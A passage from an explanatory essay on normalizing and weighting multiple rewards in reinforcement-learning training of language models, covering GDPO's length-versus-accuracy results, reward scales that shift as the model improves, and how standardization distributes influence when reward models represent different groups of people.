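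Setting priorities directly is often more effective than adjusting weights. Liu and colleagues found that halving the weight on length had little effect, because the model could meet the length limit far more easily than it could solve the problems. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With this rule, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, though 12.3% of answers were now too long. In the medication example, the developer could count helpfulness only for safe replies. The dangerous reply's helpfulness would then be 0, and the cautious reply would score higher on both measures.

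### A scale that moves during training

The reference distribution for these methods consists of the model's own current outputs. As the model changes, so does the unit.

In the mathematics experiment, models learned to satisfy the length limit almost perfectly within about 100 steps. If half of 16 answers are too long at first, the standardized gap between a short answer and a long one is 2. Later, when only one answer in 16 is too long, the gap is 4.1, so the penalty for breaking the limit about doubles. If every answer is short enough, length has no influence on that group.

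This may be useful for safety, since rare failures get a large penalty. But it makes the exchange rate between length and correctness depend on how good the model already is at each. No fixed weighted sum of the rewards describes what the model is learning to maximize, so a developer can't predict how many correct answers the model will give up for shorter ones.

The developer could instead measure the spread once, using outputs from the starting model. This keeps the exchange rate fixed, but the starting model's outputs may be very different from the trained model's. Ichihara and colleagues found that averages and spreads also differed between kinds of text, and warned that fixed values could make training unstable. Bai and colleagues take a middle course when they correct for correlations, updating their estimates gradually and giving more weight to recent batches. They wait five training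 steps before using the estimates.

### When the scores belong to people

So far, each score has measured a quality of an output, and a developer may decide that correctness matters more than brevity. If each reward model instead predicts what a different group of people wants, the formulas stay the same, but the weights determine whose wishes count. A rule that considers one group's wishes only when another group is satisfied gives the second group priority, whereas the same kind of rule wrongs nobody when it considers brevity only for correct answers.

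The unit of a pairwise reward model is especially misleading here. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about two replies. In the first group, 90% prefer the cautious reply. In the second, 60% prefer the frank one. The gap in scores is 2.2 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, so adding the scores favours the cautious reply. This looks unfair to the second group, whose gap is smaller only because its members disagree more with each other. But if we standardize each group's scores over the two replies before adding them, the replies tie, although 65% of people prefer the cautious one. Standardizing gives a divided group as much influence as a united one, so the 40% who side with the first group hardly count, and it doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels any more than adding the original scores does.

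The result also depends on how users are divided into groups. With equal weights, a group with 1% of the users counts as much as one with 99%, and a large group can double its influence by splitting in two. Weighting the standardized scores by group size solves both problems, but a small group may then lose every dispute, even over prompts that matter far more to it than to anyone else.

Standardizing for each prompt makes this worse, because it removes the evidence that a prompt matters more to one group. Suppose a model answers a question about a minority's religious practice. Members of that religion may care strongly which of two answers it gives, while everyone else has a faint preference about tone. After standardization, each group's scores have the same spread, so the larger group's faint preference wins. Using one unit for all prompts would give the minority more influence here and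 less elsewhere, which is closer to equal say.

The model's current outputs can also leave out what a group wants. If one reply in a million suits Cleo's group, a set of 16 outputs will contain such a reply for about one in 60,000 prompts. For the other prompts, all the replies are about equally bad for the group. Standardization magnifies the small differences between them, giving the group full weight on minor matters and almost none on what it cares about.

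One way to avoid these problems is to train a separate model for each kind of user. Gu and colleagues do this with different weightings of objectives such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Each user can then choose a model that fits her priorities, and nobody has to compare her gains with someone else's. This works for help with private tasks but not for decisions that affect everyone, such as whether the system should refuse dangerous requests.

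He and Maghsudi's method looks for changes that improve every objective. For each output, their formula counts negative advantages as zero and reinforces the output by its smallest advantage, so an output gets no support unless it is better than expected on every score. If each score represented a group, each group would have something like a veto. This protects minorities from losses, but it also protects the starting model's existing behavior. The method is guaranteed only to reach a point where no small change would help everyone, and many such points can exist.

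Unlike GDPO, Han and colleagues' 2026 method for predicting incomes normalizes across groups, by expressing each group's improvement over a baseline as a fraction of the most that group could gain. For a language model, a developer could train one version for each group and use that group's average improvement over the starting model as its unit. The unit would then reflect how much the group could get from the system instead of how much 16 current outputs happen to differ. This would require a training run for every group, and overoptimization could make the improvement look larger than it is. The experiments with GDPO and MO-GRPO don't show how well this would work, because their rewards measured qualities such as accuracy, length and readability rather than the wishes of different groups.
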